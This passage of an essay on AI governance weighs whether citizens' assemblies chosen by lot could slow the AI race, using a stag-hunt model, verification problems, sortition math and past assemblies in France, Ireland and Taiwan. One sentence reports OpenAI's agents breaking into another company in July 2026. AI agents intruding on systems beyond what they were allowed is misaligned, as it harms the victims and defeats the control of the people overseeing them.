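Landemore and Tang think an assembly could affect even the race between Washington and Beijing, because they believe the rivals share a common interest but don't trust each other. They borrow a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a party of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post. The stag would feed them all for days. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag would escape. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so one who trusts the others to stay will stay too.

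In their analogy, the stag is frontier AI that advances slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one country or company could win by racing. Countries are in one such hunt and companies are in another. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win, so a truce between the countries would take away the companies' best excuse.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so only some kind of enforcement could stop the race. If the race is a stag hunt instead, assurance that the other side will also stop might be enough.

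The game the two governments are in depends on how dangerous they think racing is. To use invented scores, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 20 and its rival gets nothing. If both race, each gets 5. Any racing also carries some chance of a catastrophe, which would leave both at −80 instead. These are a government's average scores, rounded to whole numbers.

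| What the government believes and does | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of catastrophe, slows down | 10 | −16 |
| 20% chance of catastrophe, races | 0 | −12 |
| 1% chance of catastrophe, slows down | 10 | −1 |
| 1% chance of catastrophe, races | 19 | 4 |

A government that believes the danger is 20% should do whatever its rival does, as in a stag hunt. It should slow down if it sees at least a 29% chance that the rival will too, and a good witness might raise its confidence to that level. But a government that believes the danger is 1% does better by racing, whether or not the rival slows down. Proof that the rival had slowed down would make racing more tempting, because racing's advantage over slowing down would grow from 5 points to 9.

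With these scores, the race becomes a stag hunt only when a government puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%. If it thought a catastrophe ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 1.2%. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends on two long-disputed questions, how likely a disaster is and how much it would matter. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included", and their argument works only for governments that take this possibility seriously enough.

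There was little sign of that in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and the White House told AI companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's request that America keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Amodei had also said that companies in democracies could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed.

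An assembly might help with the Chinese complaint, because it could ask for a slowdown without asking for an American advantage. It could do less about Trump's position, because an assurance that China will slow down doesn't give a president a reason to slow down too if he thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### Could an assembly be the witness?

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all parties believe. Verification is a job for specialists. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, they checked compliance with satellites and by sending inspectors to each other's bases. A hundred citizens chosen by lot couldn't tell from looking at a data centre how powerful a model it was training.

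Assembly members could question the inspectors in public and announce whether each side had kept its word. This would be useful if governments trusted the inspectors' skill but suspected the people who employed them. But the inspectors couldn't show everything to people from dozens of countries, because the evidence might include trade secrets or instructions for a cyberattack. The members would often have to rely on a summary, and a suspicious government would then have to trust whoever wrote it. The Chinese government might also doubt that American members were independent, and the US government would doubt that Chinese members were, since they could face pressure when they returned home.

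A witness without power can report a violation and still fail to prevent what follows. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, reported that North Korea was breaking its obligations, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. In a stag hunt, the witness only has to warn the other hunters in time when one leaves; it doesn't have to stop him. That could mean within years for nuclear weapons, but AI's rate of progress might shorten it to weeks.

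So an assembly could supply part of the assurance Landemore and Tang want, but only after governments had agreed to inspections, which is the hardest step. An assembly has better prospects within one country. A single American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once, so none would have to trust the others. An assembly could give politicians a reason to pass that law and a public standard to put in it.

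### Which jobs suit lay people?

Governing AI involves several jobs, and an assembly may be good at only some of them. Xiyue (2026) considers four in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

A citizens' assembly is best suited to deciding questions of value, such as how much risk society should bear and for what purpose. Experts have no special authority on these questions, and assembly members have months to think about them. They might decide, for instance, that nobody may run a one-in-a-thousand risk of a million deaths to make software cheaper. Engineers would then have to work out which tests could show that a system met this standard, and they may not yet be able to do so.

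Lay people are least suited to diagnosing an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, somebody had to read logs and quickly work out what the agents were doing. Xiyue adds that giving an assembly the necessary details could create an information hazard.

Emergency responses also have to be quick, but here citizens can help beforehand. Xiyue suggests that they set limits on what officials may do. For example, an assembly might let a regulator disconnect a data centre for three days on its own authority but require a vote in parliament for anything longer. This resembles the preparation Bostrom asked for in 2002, except that citizens would set limits on the emergency measures as well as support them.

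The remaining job is to review whether companies and officials behaved properly, which is close to what juries do. Members could ask whether a company reported an accident promptly or whether a regulator exceeded its powers. They would need a right to see documents, because an assembly that depended on what OpenAI chose to send it would be no better able to judge the company than any newspaper reader.

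Xiyue's division is sensible, but questions of fact will keep coming up in the first and last jobs. Members can't judge whether a company was reckless without some idea of what it should have known about the danger. The Cambridge board handled such questions in 1976 by taking most of its technical standards from national guidelines, but AI has no standards with comparable authority.

Frazier's council would mostly do the first job, choosing values for models that the federal government uses. Its members would choose three answers, so they wouldn't have to agree on one. But they couldn't write a constitution themselves, and officials and industry experts would prepare their training materials. The council also couldn't say that a model was too dangerous to build, regardless of how well its constitution made it behave.

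### Who gets the hundred seats?

A global assembly with 100 seats would represent more than 8 billion people, so filling it by simple lottery could leave large groups without a member. Take a people that makes up 1% of humanity, roughly the population of Germany. Each seat has a 99% chance of going to someone else, so the chance that this people gets no seats is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

With twenty peoples of that size, an average of seven would have no member in the assembly. A people of 8 million, about the population of Togo or Switzerland, would have no member nine times in ten. Adding seats reduces this risk slowly, and it would take about 300 seats to cut the chance of exclusion to 5% for a people of the larger size.

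Stratified selection works better. Organisers divide the population into groups, reserve seats for each in proportion to its size, and draw lots within each group. If a people making up 1% of the population has one reserved seat, its chance of having no seat falls from 37% to zero. Organisers can do the same for women and men, age groups, levels of education, or people who already distrust AI and might otherwise stay away.

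A global assembly of 100 people is too small to include every combination of characteristics. Ten world regions, two sexes, three age groups and three levels of education make 180 combinations, so organisers usually match each characteristic separately. The assembly might then have the right number of women and of Africans, but no elderly African women. It also can't give a seat to each of the UN's 193 member states. Someone has to choose which differences matter, and that choice could affect the outcome as much as the lottery does.

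The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed the climate and ecological crisis, chose its members through two lotteries. First, a computer picked 100 points on the map, with more populated areas more likely to be picked. Local organisations then recruited a few candidates near each point, and a second lottery selected a group balanced by sex, age, education and attitude to climate change. This method reached people without an internet connection or a passport, whom a chatbot survey would miss.

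Even in a perfectly balanced assembly, one unelected German represents over 80 million others. This is less of a problem if her role is to weigh arguments than if it is to bargain for Germany, but people may well expect her to bargain over the pace of AI. The national assemblies in Landemore's plan and the local ones in the Citizens' Track would let far more Germans take part, but would require combining hundreds of results.

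### What governments did with earlier assemblies

President Macron set up France's Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019 after months of protests that began over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find socially fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations, but he immediately rejected three of them.

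Counts of how many of the rest France adopted differ widely. In early 2021 the government said it was carrying out about 100, at least in part, while the environmental news site Reporterre found that only about 10% had survived unchanged. Both figures could be right, because France adopted many proposals in weaker form. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law that followed set the limit at two and a half. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

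Ireland's assemblies have a better reputation, mainly because of two referendums. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended much wider access to abortion, and 66% voted to lift the constitutional ban in 2018. But Irish governments dropped other recommendations, including a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16.

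Voters can also reject changes that began with an assembly. After Ireland's assembly on gender equality, the government held a referendum in March 2024 on two constitutional amendments, one on families and one on care. 68% voted against the family amendment and 74% against the care amendment. Some of the opposition came from people who wanted more, because the government had weakened the assembly's recommendation on care.

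The 2021 Global Assembly had the least effect of the three. The UN Secretary-General praised it, and members presented a declaration at the Glasgow climate summit that November. But no government had promised to act on the declaration, and it is hard to trace any summit decision to it. The assembly kept meeting until December, after the summit had ended.

Taiwan held an assembly on a subject closer to AI, though most of the evidence about it comes from Audrey Tang, the minister who organised it. According to Tang, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used AI to impersonate famous people. It then chose 447 volunteers by lottery to match the population. They met in 44 online rooms, and 85% supported a package that included making platforms pay for victims' losses. Parliament passed a law with support from several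 parties. Tang says such advertisements had fallen by 94% by 2025, though other measures against fraud may have contributed.

### Why some recommendations become law

In the successful cases, a government that could act on the answer had asked the question, and there was a definite next step, such as a referendum in Ireland or a bill in Taiwan. The questions were also narrow. A narrow question, such as whether to allow same-sex marriage, makes it hard for a government to adopt only part of the answer. With a list of 149 climate measures, a government can adopt the easy ones and claim success.

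None of this proves that a promise or a referendum causes politicians to act. Irish leaders who sent abortion to an assembly may already have expected the law to change and wanted someone else to recommend it first. Governments can also avoid convening an assembly when they fear what it will recommend, so one on a subject as divisive as the pace of AI would probably have less influence than the record of past assemblies suggests.

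In 2020 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, collected data on 55 deliberative processes and found that in about three-quarters of them the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. Many of these processes were local and dealt with subjects such as planning and transport. They didn't face opposition from an industry worth trillions of dollars or fears that a rival would use a delay to become a superpower, as recommendations to slow AI development might.

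Rules that force politicians to respond may help when governments are reluctant to act on an assembly's recommendations. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council chosen by lot picks subjects for citizens' assemblies. Parliament has to debate the recommendations and explain any that it rejects. This is roughly what the Citizens' Track means by a docking point, although the UN Global Dialogue, unlike Ostbelgien's parliament, can't pass laws on the subjects it debates.

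A stronger UN body is legally possible. The Orbital describes a report by two democracy organisations on how the General Assembly could use Article 22 of the UN Charter to set up a permanent framework for citizens' assemblies, which would give an assembly on AI a host and a secretariat. But most General Assembly resolutions don't bind member states, so the citizens would be advising a body whose own role is mainly advisory. Landemore accepts this and hopes for something like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court could enforce when the UN adopted it in 1948. The two treaties that turned most of it into binding law did not take effect until 1976. She also wants countries that refuse to take part to lose access to chips and computing power, but American companies design most of the advanced chips, so the threat would have little force against the United States.

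Assemblies are also temporary, so governments can wait until they are over. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on groups chosen by lot, and argues for more attention to enduring democratic publics, which shape how people act together over time. The Irish cases fit this criticism, because campaigners had worked for same-sex marriage and abortion rights for years before either assembly met, and were still there to canvass voters when the referendums came. After the French convention closed, some of its members founded an association to defend their proposals, but by then the government was already rewriting them.
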